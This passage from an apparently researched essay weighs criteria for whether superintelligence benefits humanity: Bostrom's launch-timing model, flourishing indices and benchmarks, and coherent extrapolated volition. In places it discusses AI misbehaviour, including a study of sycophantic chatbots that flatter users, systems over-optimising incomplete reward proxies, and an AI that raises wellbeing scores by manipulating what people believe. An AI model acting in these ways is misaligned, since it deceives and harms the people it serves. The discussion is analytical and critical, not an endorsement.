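The same assumption can also justify speeding up development and then pausing before launch, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is 20 years away, safety research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then, and launching today would carry a 50% risk. If decision-makers could have the system immediately, the best plan in the model is to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26%. Keeping to the original schedule and then pausing for 11 months would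 bring the risk down to about 10%, but too many people would die while waiting.

If the length of a pause is fixed, developers also can't adjust it to what they might learn along the way. In another version of the model, they don't know how dangerous the system is, and they test it each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A dangerous system is more likely to fail. In one scenario, acting on the tests doubles the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years but slightly raises the risk. Tests help only if developers are willing to hold back a system that fails them. Bostrom also lists many ways a real pause could go wrong, such as work moving to military projects or a temporary ban becoming permanent.

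### Old and young, sick and healthy

An average hides large conflicts of interest. Suppose that the risk starts at 50%, safety research cuts it by 10% a year, and each person applies the formula for the best launch date to their own risk of death. Someone with a 6% chance of dying each year, like many 80-year-olds, should want a launch once the risk falls to 36%, after about three years. Someone with a 0.5% chance, typical of middle age in a rich country, should want to wait until the risk falls to 4%, after about 24 years. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring, so for now they would lose almost no years of life by waiting.

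People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that the old, sick, poor and miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, and so should a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the worse off. He argues that this holds even though poor countries have younger populations, because people there still have fewer years left on average. He doesn't calculate how much sooner the launch should be.

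The argument gives priority to the old if being badly off means having few years left, and to the young if it means having lived only a short time so far. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example in which two people, aged 10 and 20, will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. With only one dose available, it seems implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim. He prefers to compare total lifespans, which are the same for both.

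He applies this comparison to the lives people would have without superintelligence. A prioritarian could instead compare how lives actually turn out, which would give a reason to wait longer. The worst-off people would then include every child who died in a failed launch, since a five-year-old would have had only five years of life, compared with 80 for an 80-year-old.

The idea that a life can be long enough is a further reason to wait. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little. This differs from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which gives everyone a claim to a normal lifespan, however long that is, so the claim would grow if people normally lived to 500. On a strict full-cup view, a healthy 30-year-old who is sure to reach 70 gains nothing from the 1,360 years after that. They should accept almost no risk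 for a longer life, although they could accept a risk of up to 50% if success made their 40 years to age 70 twice as good. A 75-year-old would have little to lose from either waiting or taking the risk.

Bostrom thinks the full-cup view confuses age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that now come with it. Most of the hospital patients over 80 valued their remaining time highly even in poor health, which supports him. But they were weighing months of life, so their answers don't show whether a healthy person who had already lived for several centuries would still value another. Someone could hold that even a healthy person eventually runs out of things worth doing, and the usual evidence about QALYs neither supports nor refutes that.

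### Objections and replies

As in Jones's models, a 97% chance that everyone dies scores the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom accepts this in a footnote, saying that the risk can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One LessWrong commenter objected that nearly everyone would be appalled by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The commenter added that the gamble seems even worse, because the plan would at least leave survivors who could have descendants and rebuild.

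Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that egalitarians would object to the lottery because it leaves some people dead and others with very long lives. These are reasons to think the lottery is worse than its score, but not reasons to think the gamble is better. Launching a system that will probably kill everyone is also more serious than the phrase "allowing technology to advance" suggests.

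Another commenter pointed out that some outcomes would be worse than death, since whoever controls a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. QALYs can represent such outcomes with negative weights. If failure meant 1,400 years of life at a weight of −1 instead of death, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 49%.

The model also largely leaves out other ways of extending life. If ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 200, the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching would fall to 86%, and the effect on timing could be larger. In the scenario where the system is five years away and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if death rates fall to their post-superintelligence level as soon as the system is ready. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against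 ageing could push the best launch date back considerably, possibly by decades. His critics complain that he models safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He answered that progress on longevity has been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause as late as possible. Any realistic chance of a breakthrough would still lengthen the delays in his main results.

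A broader objection is that people want more than their own survival. Jan Kulveit commented on LessWrong that people also want to live in a world they understand, and want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, and that AI could help people understand the world. Häggström objects that this covers only concern for people alive today, whereas he also cares about future generations. He predicts that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, but Bostrom has no survey showing the opposite. Häggström thinks it would be paternalistic to override such a refusal on the grounds that people are confused about their own interests, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

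Bostrom has a harder time dealing with people's desire for the world not to end, because the model leaves out everyone who might live later. He says this belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he has put off and may never write. Some commenters doubted that most people care much about distant generations. One pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. But people who care less about future generations than about themselves can still care whether humanity goes extinct.

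Bostrom generally answers that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but regards it as one component of a more plausible view, or one voting bloc in a "moral parliament" of ethical theories. He thinks it useful to work out what each component implies on its own. Häggström calls this a deniability clause and says that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. Even if one accepts Bostrom's answer, the case for speed weakens quickly once other components are given weight. One commenter started from a scenario with an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, in which the best delay is eight months, and supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. They would then wait 11 years, which lowers their expected remaining life from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk of extinction from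 about 19% to 6%.

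## Indices of human flourishing

Indices of human flourishing try to include friendship, purpose and contentment, which consumption and years of life don't directly measure. In this literature, flourishing means a life that is good in all its main aspects. Researchers measure it by asking people about each aspect and combining the answers into a score. By this standard, superintelligence benefits humanity if people score higher with it than they would without it.

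### What the surveys ask

Cantril's ladder is a widely used survey question that asks people to imagine a ladder on which 0 is the worst possible life and 10 is the best, and to say which step they are on. Gallup asks it in more than 140 countries, and the annual World Happiness Report ranks countries by their average answer over three years. Finland came first in 2026. The report also covers positive and negative emotions, but the ranking leaves them out, as Scientific American explains.

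Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard, proposed a broader measure in 2017. He chose five things that nearly everyone wants and that people value for their own sake: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, a sense of purpose, good character, and close relationships. He added financial and material stability because it helps people keep the other five. The questionnaire has two questions for each of the six domains, answered from 0 to 10. *Flourishing as a Pathway to Well-Being in Obesity Care* prints all twelve. One statement about relationships is "My relationships are as satisfying as I would want them to be", and one about character is that the respondent always acts to promote good, even in difficult situations.

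*The Global Flourishing Study* describes a survey of more than 200,000 people in 22 countries. Researchers plan to question the same people every year for five years, which can help show, for example, whether loneliness precedes unhappiness or follows it.

The ladder can also be part of a broader index. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* combines 15 questions on VanderWeele's first five domains, using answers that 1.2 million people in 162 countries gave between 2009 and 2019. Two of the 15 use the ladder, one for life now and one for life in about five years. Two countries with the same ladder scores can therefore have different index scores, for example if people in one are healthier.

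### Return on Flourishing

In *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), Keyun Ruan and Jonathan Teubner of VanderWeele's programme and John Bremen of the consultancy WTW propose judging AI by such an index. They argue that companies judge AI by adoption, productivity and profit, which show little about whether it improves people's lives. Their alternative has six dimensions, each measured by combining people's own reports with other records.

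| Dimension | What people report | What other records show |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Pain, sleep quality | Healthy life expectancy |
| Emotional | Life satisfaction, stress | Suicide and self-harm rates |
| Financial | Worry about normal expenses | Poverty, debt |
| Relational | Loneliness, trust | Volunteering, social isolation |
| Spiritual | Meaning, hope | Religious or contemplative practice |
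| Planetary | Connection to nature | Biodiversity, greenhouse-gas emissions |

The records are included because surveys are too slow and expensive for companies that are adopting AI quickly. The records can be hard to interpret, however. For example, more people may use mental-health services because more people are distressed or because help has become easier to get.

The overall score, *F*, is a weighted sum of the six dimensions:

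*F* = ω₁*PW* + ω₂*EW* + ω₃*FW* + ω₄*RW* + ω₅*SW* + ω₆*PLW*

Here *PW* is physical well-being, *EW* is emotional well-being, and so on down the table. The weights, ω, add up to 1 and reflect how much a society cares about each dimension. A second set of weights can give some people's flourishing more importance than others', for example to reduce inequality. Return on Flourishing (RoF) is then the change in flourishing divided by the resources spent:

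RoF = Δ*F* / *C*

If an AI project costs $1 million and raises *F* from 6.5 to 6.7, its return is 0.2 points per million dollars.

The expanded version of the formula subtracts flourishing at the start of a period from flourishing at the end. If flourishing would have risen more without the project, the project did harm even though the formula shows a gain. Ruan and colleagues recognise this elsewhere and want evaluators to compare the result with what would otherwise have happened. Evaluators can do this when a company introduces a chatbot in some offices before others. It is much harder for superintelligence, because there would be no second world without it to use for comparison.

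Dividing by cost also favours cheap projects. A project that costs $1 million and adds 0.2 points has ten times the return of one that costs $100 million and adds 2 points. This ratio is useful for dividing a budget among many small projects, but in deciding whether to build superintelligence, the total change in people's lives would matter far more than the cost.

An average score also ignores deaths. If a disaster killed everyone who scored below 5, the average would go up. Some economists avoid this problem by counting WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, so people who die stop adding to the total. Ruan and colleagues object that a single life-satisfaction score can hide a decline in one part of life. The scale also doesn't specify what score is equivalent to being dead, because its bottom is the worst possible life, not death. If that score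 is 0, someone at 3 loses three points for each year of life they miss, but if it is 2, they lose only one. Researchers therefore can't use the index to weigh better lives against a risk of extinction until they settle what score death should get.

### Trading one part of life for another

A weighted sum lets a gain in one dimension make up for a loss in another. Suppose one person scores 9 on five dimensions and 1 on the sixth, perhaps because they have no friends, while another scores 7 on all six. With equal weights, the first person ranks higher, averaging 7.7. The geometric mean, which is the sixth root of the product of the six scores, reverses the order, giving the first person 6.2 and the second 7.

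The geometric mean penalizes low scores less than it may appear to. The friendless person would catch up by raising their lowest score from 1 to 2. If their other five scores were all 10, a lowest score of 1.2 would be enough. But a score of 0 makes the total 0, whatever the other scores are. Some models of the long-term future's value also multiply factors, so a single factor of 0 makes the whole value 0.

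The result also depends on whether the dimensions are combined before or after averaging across people. Suppose half the population scores 9 for health and 1 for relationships, and the other half scores the reverse. The national average is 5 on both dimensions, so the geometric mean of the averages is 5, but each person's geometric mean is 3.

Ruan and colleagues keep the weighted sum and add safeguards. They would normally approve or expand an AI project only if it meets five conditions:

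- it raises overall flourishing compared with what would have happened without it
- no important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance
- no group that it substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss
- the result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods
- no feasible alternative design does better

In one hypothetical example, a company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15%, errors fall by 12% and the project makes money, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and a sense of meaning in their work. The project would count as a success in an ordinary business case. Under the safeguards, the company has to redesign it, for example by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains through higher pay, and then measure the results again.

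The safeguards handle the friendless person better than the geometric mean does, because no number of 9s can make up for a score below the threshold. But almost any technology that transforms the economy will seriously harm somebody in some respect, so the verdict depends heavily on where the thresholds are set. Ruan and colleagues leave the thresholds to public deliberation, and they haven't yet tested the weights or the framework in a field trial.

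The paper states that Return on Flourishing is not ready to serve on its own as an AI's reward function, the formula that a system learns to maximise. But it also proposes adding flourishing to the goals of AI systems through the formula *R* = αΠ + β*F*, where Π is profit or another conventional target and *F* is flourishing. As superintelligence makes goods abundant, β would approach 1, so that flourishing dominates. The formula has no thresholds, so a system that maximised it could make the trades that the safeguards forbid.

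### Scoring what chatbots write

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a 1,229-question test for AI models. It covers VanderWeele's six domains and a seventh, faith and spirituality. Gloo, a technology company that works with Christian organisations, directed the research. More than three-quarters of the questions have fixed answers, and many of these come from existing exams on subjects such as anatomy, moral philosophy and personal finance. The rest ask for advice, and other AI models, acting as experts in each domain, grade the replies. A financial answer that recommends talking to one's family can also earn points for relationships.

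Each dimension's score is the geometric mean of three results: accuracy on the fixed-answer questions, the quality of advice on that dimension, and how well advice on other topics supports it. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimensions. Hilliard and colleagues count a score of 90 out of 100 as strong support for flourishing, though they admit this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. None of the 28 models reached it. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 72. The average was 60 overall and 35 for faith.

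The geometric mean made little difference to the highest overall scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 72 overall, and an ordinary average of its seven scores would have been 73, even though it scored just 43 for faith. The geometric mean penalizes a low score heavily only when that score is close to zero.

Scores have risen since then. In Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), published in June, the best of 36 models scored 83 to 84, and the average for faith was 80. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from better models, because Gloo had also changed the test. The question set had shrunk to 807 by December 2025, according to Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025).

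Gloo also runs a version in which the grading models take a Christian point of view. On the same questions, every model's overall score fell by between 4 and 19 points, and the average for faith dropped from 80 to 50. The results therefore depend heavily on the graders' idea of a good life. The decision to score faith separately is also open to dispute. VanderWeele regards religious community as a route to flourishing, like family, work and education, rather than a component of it. Gloo made faith a component partly because surveys find that people who belong to an active church tend to do better in other areas of life, but that finding is an argument for treating it as a route.

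The scores are not very stable either. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the fixed-answer questions about character fell from 83% in December to 37% in June. Scores for GPT OSS 120B, a downloadable model whose weights don't change, rose from 0 to the 70s and 80s on several questions about faith. Gloo can't fully explain the shifts and notes that the grading models may have changed.

A more basic limitation is that the benchmark scores what chatbots write without testing whether following their advice helps people. A detailed, step-by-step answer about treating chronic foot pain scored only 21, partly because it cited no sources, though it might still have helped someone with that condition.

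### Satisfied users

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for three weeks to study chatbots that flatter users by agreeing with them. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might well be making a mistake, so that agreement could do some harm.

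Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than users of the other chatbots. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social lives than users of the neutral chatbot, averaging 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent as much time with other people as before, and their general mood was no better or worse. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

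A company that went by its users' ratings would therefore choose the chatbot that left them slightly less happy with their friends. The result shows that satisfaction with an AI system and with one's social life can move in opposite directions. The effect is small, though, and three weeks is a short time. The comparison is with a neutral chatbot, so it doesn't show whether people would be better off with no chatbot at all.

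An index with questions about relationships could detect this decline but might not identify its cause. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues think this narrower gap explains the lower satisfaction more than any change in how people behaved. Friends may have been just as understanding as before but compared less well with a chatbot that always agreed. If so, a system could also raise people's relationship scores by teaching them to expect less of their friends.

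### Changing the respondents

Answers to survey questions depend partly on what people compare their lives with. If a superintelligence convinced someone on step 6 of the ladder that no better life was possible, they would move to step 10, although nothing else had changed. Conversely, if medicine made it possible to live for centuries in perfect health, someone on step 7 who didn't yet have access to it might move down to step 3, even if their own life had improved a little. The scale also stops at 10, so it can't measure how far a life exceeds the best that people can now imagine.

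A system could also change how people feel. The whole questionnaire would fail for people in Nozick's experience machine. They would report satisfying friendships with companions who don't exist, a strong sense of purpose and no money worries. They might rate their physical health at 10 even though they were floating in a tank, and they could give themselves full marks for character because they would remember a lifetime of good deeds they never did. Although VanderWeele's list resembles an objective list theory of welfare, since it includes character and relationships as well as happiness, the questionnaire measures all of them through what people believe about themselves.

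The records that Ruan and colleagues add would reveal whether people were in the machine, because people in tanks don't volunteer or visit their neighbours. But a system rewarded for those records could also produce them by forcing everyone to spend their week on volunteer work that helps nobody.

Dividing by cost makes changing people's minds even more attractive. Suppose moving a family out of damp housing costs $50,000 and raises their score by one point, while a series of persuasive conversations costs $5 and has the same effect. The conversations have 10,000 times the return per dollar. The safeguards might not prevent this, because scores could rise in every dimension and for every group. The only obstacle would be the requirement to check the result against other measures, which works only if the system can't influence those measures too.

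Forbidding AI to change what people feel or want would be too strict, since good teachers and therapists do both, and most of their students and patients are glad of it. But people who have lived with poverty or oppression sometimes learn to want very little and report that they are content. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences, and they are one reason capability theorists prefer to measure what people are able to do. A hedonist would reply that contentment is good for people wherever it comes from, so a superintelligence that made everyone blissful by altering their brains would have succeeded. Asking people afterwards wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the same alteration could make them approve of it. Asking them beforehand is better, but they may not understand what they are agreeing to.

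### What the list leaves out

The list of questions in a flourishing index would be incomplete even if nobody tampered with the answers. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target, as when schools teach only what is on the exam. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when an incomplete target does more harm than good.

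In one model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. A machine receives a goal that includes only some of these features. If it settles on a final state, every feature missing from the goal will be at its lowest possible level, because any resources still supporting that feature could have raised one that the goal includes.

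That may not be a disaster, since the lowest level of some features is tolerable. A second theorem shows that the person can end up below any given level of utility if two conditions hold. First, at least one omitted feature must be able to get bad enough. Second, for any given level of utility, the achievable states that are at least that good must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, typically because marginal utility diminishes or because each further unit takes more resources.

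Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about four things equally but tell the system to pursue only two of them, advertising revenue and the quality of engagement. The squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. The numbers below show one possible path, with no score allowed to go below zero.

| | Start | Midway | End |
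|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Quality of engagement | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Diversity of content | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Well-being of the community | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| **Score on the system's goal** | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| **Total value to the designers** | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

The system does good at first, so someone who checked midway would see an improvement. After that, its own score keeps rising while total flourishing falls below its starting level.

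Indices of flourishing leave out a good deal. VanderWeele doesn't regard his list as exhaustive, and neither his domains nor the six dimensions of Ruan and colleagues list knowledge or political freedom separately. Free and well-informed people tend to be healthier and happier, so a system designed to raise scores has a reason to protect their freedom even if the index omits it. The model excludes this possibility by assuming that omitted features only use up resources. The reason is a good one today, when governments and companies need people's knowledge and cooperation to get much done, but it is weaker for a superintelligence that could keep people healthy and cheerful without consulting them.

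Later research found the same rise and fall in practice. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on badly specified goals, cites a 2022 study in which Gao and colleagues trained language models to score well with an imperfect judge. As training went on, the scores from a better judge first rose and then fell. The paper also cites Karwowski and colleagues (2023) among those who have discussed limiting how hard a system optimises.

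Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. The first is for the machine to leave every feature omitted from its goal exactly as it was, so that any progress on the goal is a real improvement. Nobody knows how to guarantee this for features that nobody has listed. The second is for people to revise the goal regularly so that it always names the things they care about most at the time. In their model, this makes people steadily better off as long as the machine doesn't waste resources, lets them change its goal, and alters the world slowly enough for them to react. The repeated trials that Ruan and colleagues recommend follow much the same pattern.

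A superintelligence could easily do great harm before people could use these indices to detect it and revise the system's goal. The Global Flourishing Study surveys people once a year, and the World Happiness Report averages three years of answers. Revising the goal also depends on people noticing that something they value is disappearing, and they won't notice if the system has already led them to stop valuing it.

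## What humanity would want on reflection

People can add a missing item to a flourishing index only if they know what it is. One way around this, which philosophers call indirect normativity, is to specify a procedure for finding out what is good and have a wiser mind carry it out. Someone who knows nothing about cars does much the same when they ask a mechanic to pick the car they would choose if they had the mechanic's knowledge. *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (Bostrom, 2006) gives the main reason to involve a superintelligence, which is that it could be better at ethics than people are, to the extent that ethics depends on thinking well. By this standard, superintelligence benefits humanity if it brings about a future that people would want after learning far more and thinking far longer than they can now.

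### Fred and the two boxes

The best-known procedure is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied how to make powerful AI safe. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man, Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls taking box A Fred's decision and having box B his volition, because Fred would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. A helper who gave him box A would be doing what he said without helping him.

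Most questions about the future are harder than this one, so the AI has to imagine larger changes to Fred. Yudkowsky lists four:

- He knows more, for example which box holds the diamond.
- He thinks faster and better. If he planned to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, another week of thought might show him a much simpler way.
- He is closer to the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. In fact he hates Steve, although he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred in him, he would be horrified by his decision.
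- He has "grown up farther together" with everyone else, arguing with other people and learning from them, rather than reflecting alone in a padded cell.

The AI would model these changes for everybody and act where the resulting wishes agree. People's own views about reflection also count, so if Fred wouldn't want his hatred to influence the result, the AI would leave it out. Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic" because humanity might use it only once, to design a constitution or some better system to replace it.

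He uses three terms to judge how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred wouldn't want the banana if he had it but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to Fred as he is today. At a short distance, Fred agrees as soon as he hears it; at a medium distance, he needs a long education first; and at a long distance, he finds it incomprehensible.

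Wishes are coherent when many people share them strongly, with little spread or muddle, and few people strongly oppose them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity can outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this is not a majority vote. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia page that presents Yudkowsky's later thinking, gives the example that nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but they might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

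Yudkowsky also wanted the system to require less agreement to stop something than to start it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That is a good reason not to destroy the world's cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with them. While finishing the essay, he began to doubt that the first version of the system should contain this rule, because a system that requires wide agreement for every change might never get the agreement needed to correct its own design.

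### Doing what is right instead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers giving the AI a simpler instruction, to do whatever is morally right, and letting it work out what that is. Nobody then has to decide whose wishes count or how to extrapolate them, but the right action may be terrible for people. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, quotes Bostrom's example, in which hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so the only right action is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then convert all the matter it can reach into "hedonium", which produces pleasure as efficiently as possible. Running human minds is unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die.

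Under a second instruction in the book, meant to leave more room for human wishes, the AI chooses from the morally permissible actions one that humanity's CEV would prefer. This works well if morality consists mainly of prohibitions, such as those on killing and lying. It gives no protection in the hedonium case, where the moral theory permits only the best action and both instructions therefore lead to the same result.

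Bostrom says he would be inclined to keep the Milky Way for humans, animals and their descendants and let the AI convert the other hundred billion galaxies. He thinks this is compatible with giving morality great weight, because the loss is a tiny fraction of the total. Häggström replies that the choice affects only the Milky Way, where Bostrom's preference might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He compares the argument from fractions to excusing a murder because seven billion people are still alive. He admits he shares Bostrom's preference and objects only to calling it moral. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true as Bostrom defines it, Häggström is right. But many people will take their reluctance to give up the galaxy as evidence that the theory is false.

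*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defends a version that works even if there are no moral facts. It argues that once AI systems have proved trustworthy and good at philosophy, they should pursue whatever is objectively best. If they find that nothing is, they should act on a compromise between the views people would reach on reflection. For example, if half of humanity would accept the total view, 30% a person-affecting view and 20% a critical-level view, the AI would choose what a parliament with seats in those proportions would choose.

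The instructions compare as follows:

| Instruction | What it assumes | What happens if there are no moral facts |
|---|---|---|
| Follow CEV | People would agree about enough after reflection | Nothing changes |
| Do what is morally right | Moral facts exist and the AI can discover them | The AI follows CEV instead or shuts down |
| Choose what CEV prefers among permissible actions | Moral facts exist, and people would agree about enough | The AI shuts down |
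| Do what is best, or else compromise | The AI can tell whether moral facts exist | The AI follows the compromise |

Productivity Readers' 2020 summary of *Superintelligence* includes the fallback for moral rightness. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has no such fallback because it depends on facts about people, not on moral facts that hold whatever people think. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* goes further and equates what is right with what people would want after this kind of reflection. People can use CEV without accepting that theory, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that CEV's output would have no moral authority.

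If some moral argument would convince every open-minded person, the extrapolated people would accept it, and CEV and moral rightness would recommend the same thing. They differ if there is a moral truth that people would not care about even after perfect reflection. In *Superintelligence 24*, a LessWrong reading group discussion, KatjaGrace (2015) asks whether an objective morality that nobody cared about would be relevant at all. Bentham's Bulldog answers that a true moral claim describes something people should care about, so they should revise any wishes that conflict with it. Someone who doubts that such truths exist will see this as a reason to prefer CEV.

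### Whether reflection leads to agreement

Yudkowsky had reasons to expect at least some agreement: many disputes rest on factual mistakes or poor solutions to shared problems, and people might disown some of the impulses that set them against each other. He also argued that the wishes of groups that hate each other cancel out, while those of people like Gandhi, who loved everyone, add up. But he accepted that the AI might find no wishes that humanity shared, in which case it should shut down rather than force an answer.

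In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that reflection would probably not bring people's views close enough together to reach the best futures. Today's agreement on all-purpose goods such as health and wealth doesn't persuade them, and some moral agreement only reflects pressure to conform. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also hardly begun to reflect, so small differences between their views could still grow, just as two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but can be far apart after a hundred miles.

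Past moral progress is weak evidence too. We judge it by modern values, so history is bound to look like movement towards them. Some of that progress also came from groups that campaigned for themselves, which chickens and digital minds designed to enjoy servitude can't do.

The main argument is a dilemma about moral facts. If they exist, they may be very strange, and people might accept them without acting on them, much as many people believe they should give more to charity and don't. If believing a moral truth did make people act on it, they might prefer not to learn it. If there are no moral facts, people who start with different moral views are not guaranteed to reach the same ones. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, from a vast range including many no human has had. People would also have to decide how to reflect, including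 how much weight to give their first intuitions and how far to depart from them.

The part of this argument about motivation weakens the case for CEV less than it weakens the hope that people will improve the world by themselves, because an AI that acts on what people would want doesn't first need to change what they want now. But people would have to agree to build it, and Forethought suspects that many would see their idealised selves as alien. For example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that after ages of ethical reflection they would spend the money on strangers, but they will probably still buy the present.

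The comparison with walkers also leaves out part of Yudkowsky's procedure, in which the extrapolated people argue with one another as their views develop. Arguing could bring their views closer together. It could equally split them into several camps, with membership depending on who talked to whom first. If they did all agree, social pressure might explain it as well as good reasons would.

A better reply is that CEV can work with much less agreement than MacAskill and Moorhouse look for. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of what is possible. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity would want only "emergency first aid" from the AI, such as protection from extinction, and would prefer to work out the rest for itself. People could quite plausibly agree on that much. But CEV might then offer no guidance on whether to fill distant galaxies with copies of the happiest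 possible mind, varied civilisations, or nothing.

### Trading instead of agreeing

People who still disagree after reflection can bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can acquire most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money. Similarly, a majority that wants a pleasant human civilisation could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to a minority of total utilitarians. Both groups would get nearly everything they want. If few possible futures are mostly great, Forethought considers this kind of moral trade the most likely way to reach one.

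Groups that want the same resources can sometimes all do well by pooling them. Suppose one group cares only about bliss, another cares only about wisdom, and each controls half of all resources. If they use their halves separately, each gets 50% of what it could have had with all the resources. If they jointly create minds that are both blissful and wise, and such minds are 80% as good by each group's standard as minds built for that standard alone, each gets 80%.

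Such compromises are harder when both groups have very specific goals and always want more. Two groups that value worship but serve different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Great wealth could make this problem more common, because people who have satisfied their other wants will spend the rest on wants that never run out, such as owning more galaxies than a rival. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, altruists would be about one in 100 of the people whose wants grow in proportion to their resources, which is a better starting position but still a weak one.

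Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless an animal lover meets their demands. If suffering counts for much more than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the good in the future.

Yudkowsky's later version of CEV faces a similar danger. It uses Bostrom's idea of a parliament in which delegates bargain, knowing that one of them will be made dictator at random if they fail to agree. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the talks fail and heaven is worth 1, the other 99% can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would be better off giving the 1% all resources in exchange for a promise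 not to create the hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out a random dictator as the fallback. Another fallback might avoid the problem, but somebody has to choose it before the bargaining starts.

Trade only partly replaces agreement, because people still have to agree on the rules of the bargain. The outcome also depends on how much power each group starts with. If only a few people hold power, they may not include anyone whose moral view is right. A majority can also ban what a minority values most.

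### Whose wishes count

CEV gives equal weight to every human alive when the AI runs it, including infants and members of tribes that have never heard of AI. It gives no direct weight to animals, the dead or people not yet born. Yudkowsky defends this choice because it can be corrected. If living people would decide on reflection that chimpanzees should have a say, the AI will give them one, whereas a vote built in from the start could be a permanent mistake. Arbital adds that a small minority that cares strongly about animals could probably protect them, since hardly anyone would gain much from hurting them once superintelligence had made everybody rich.

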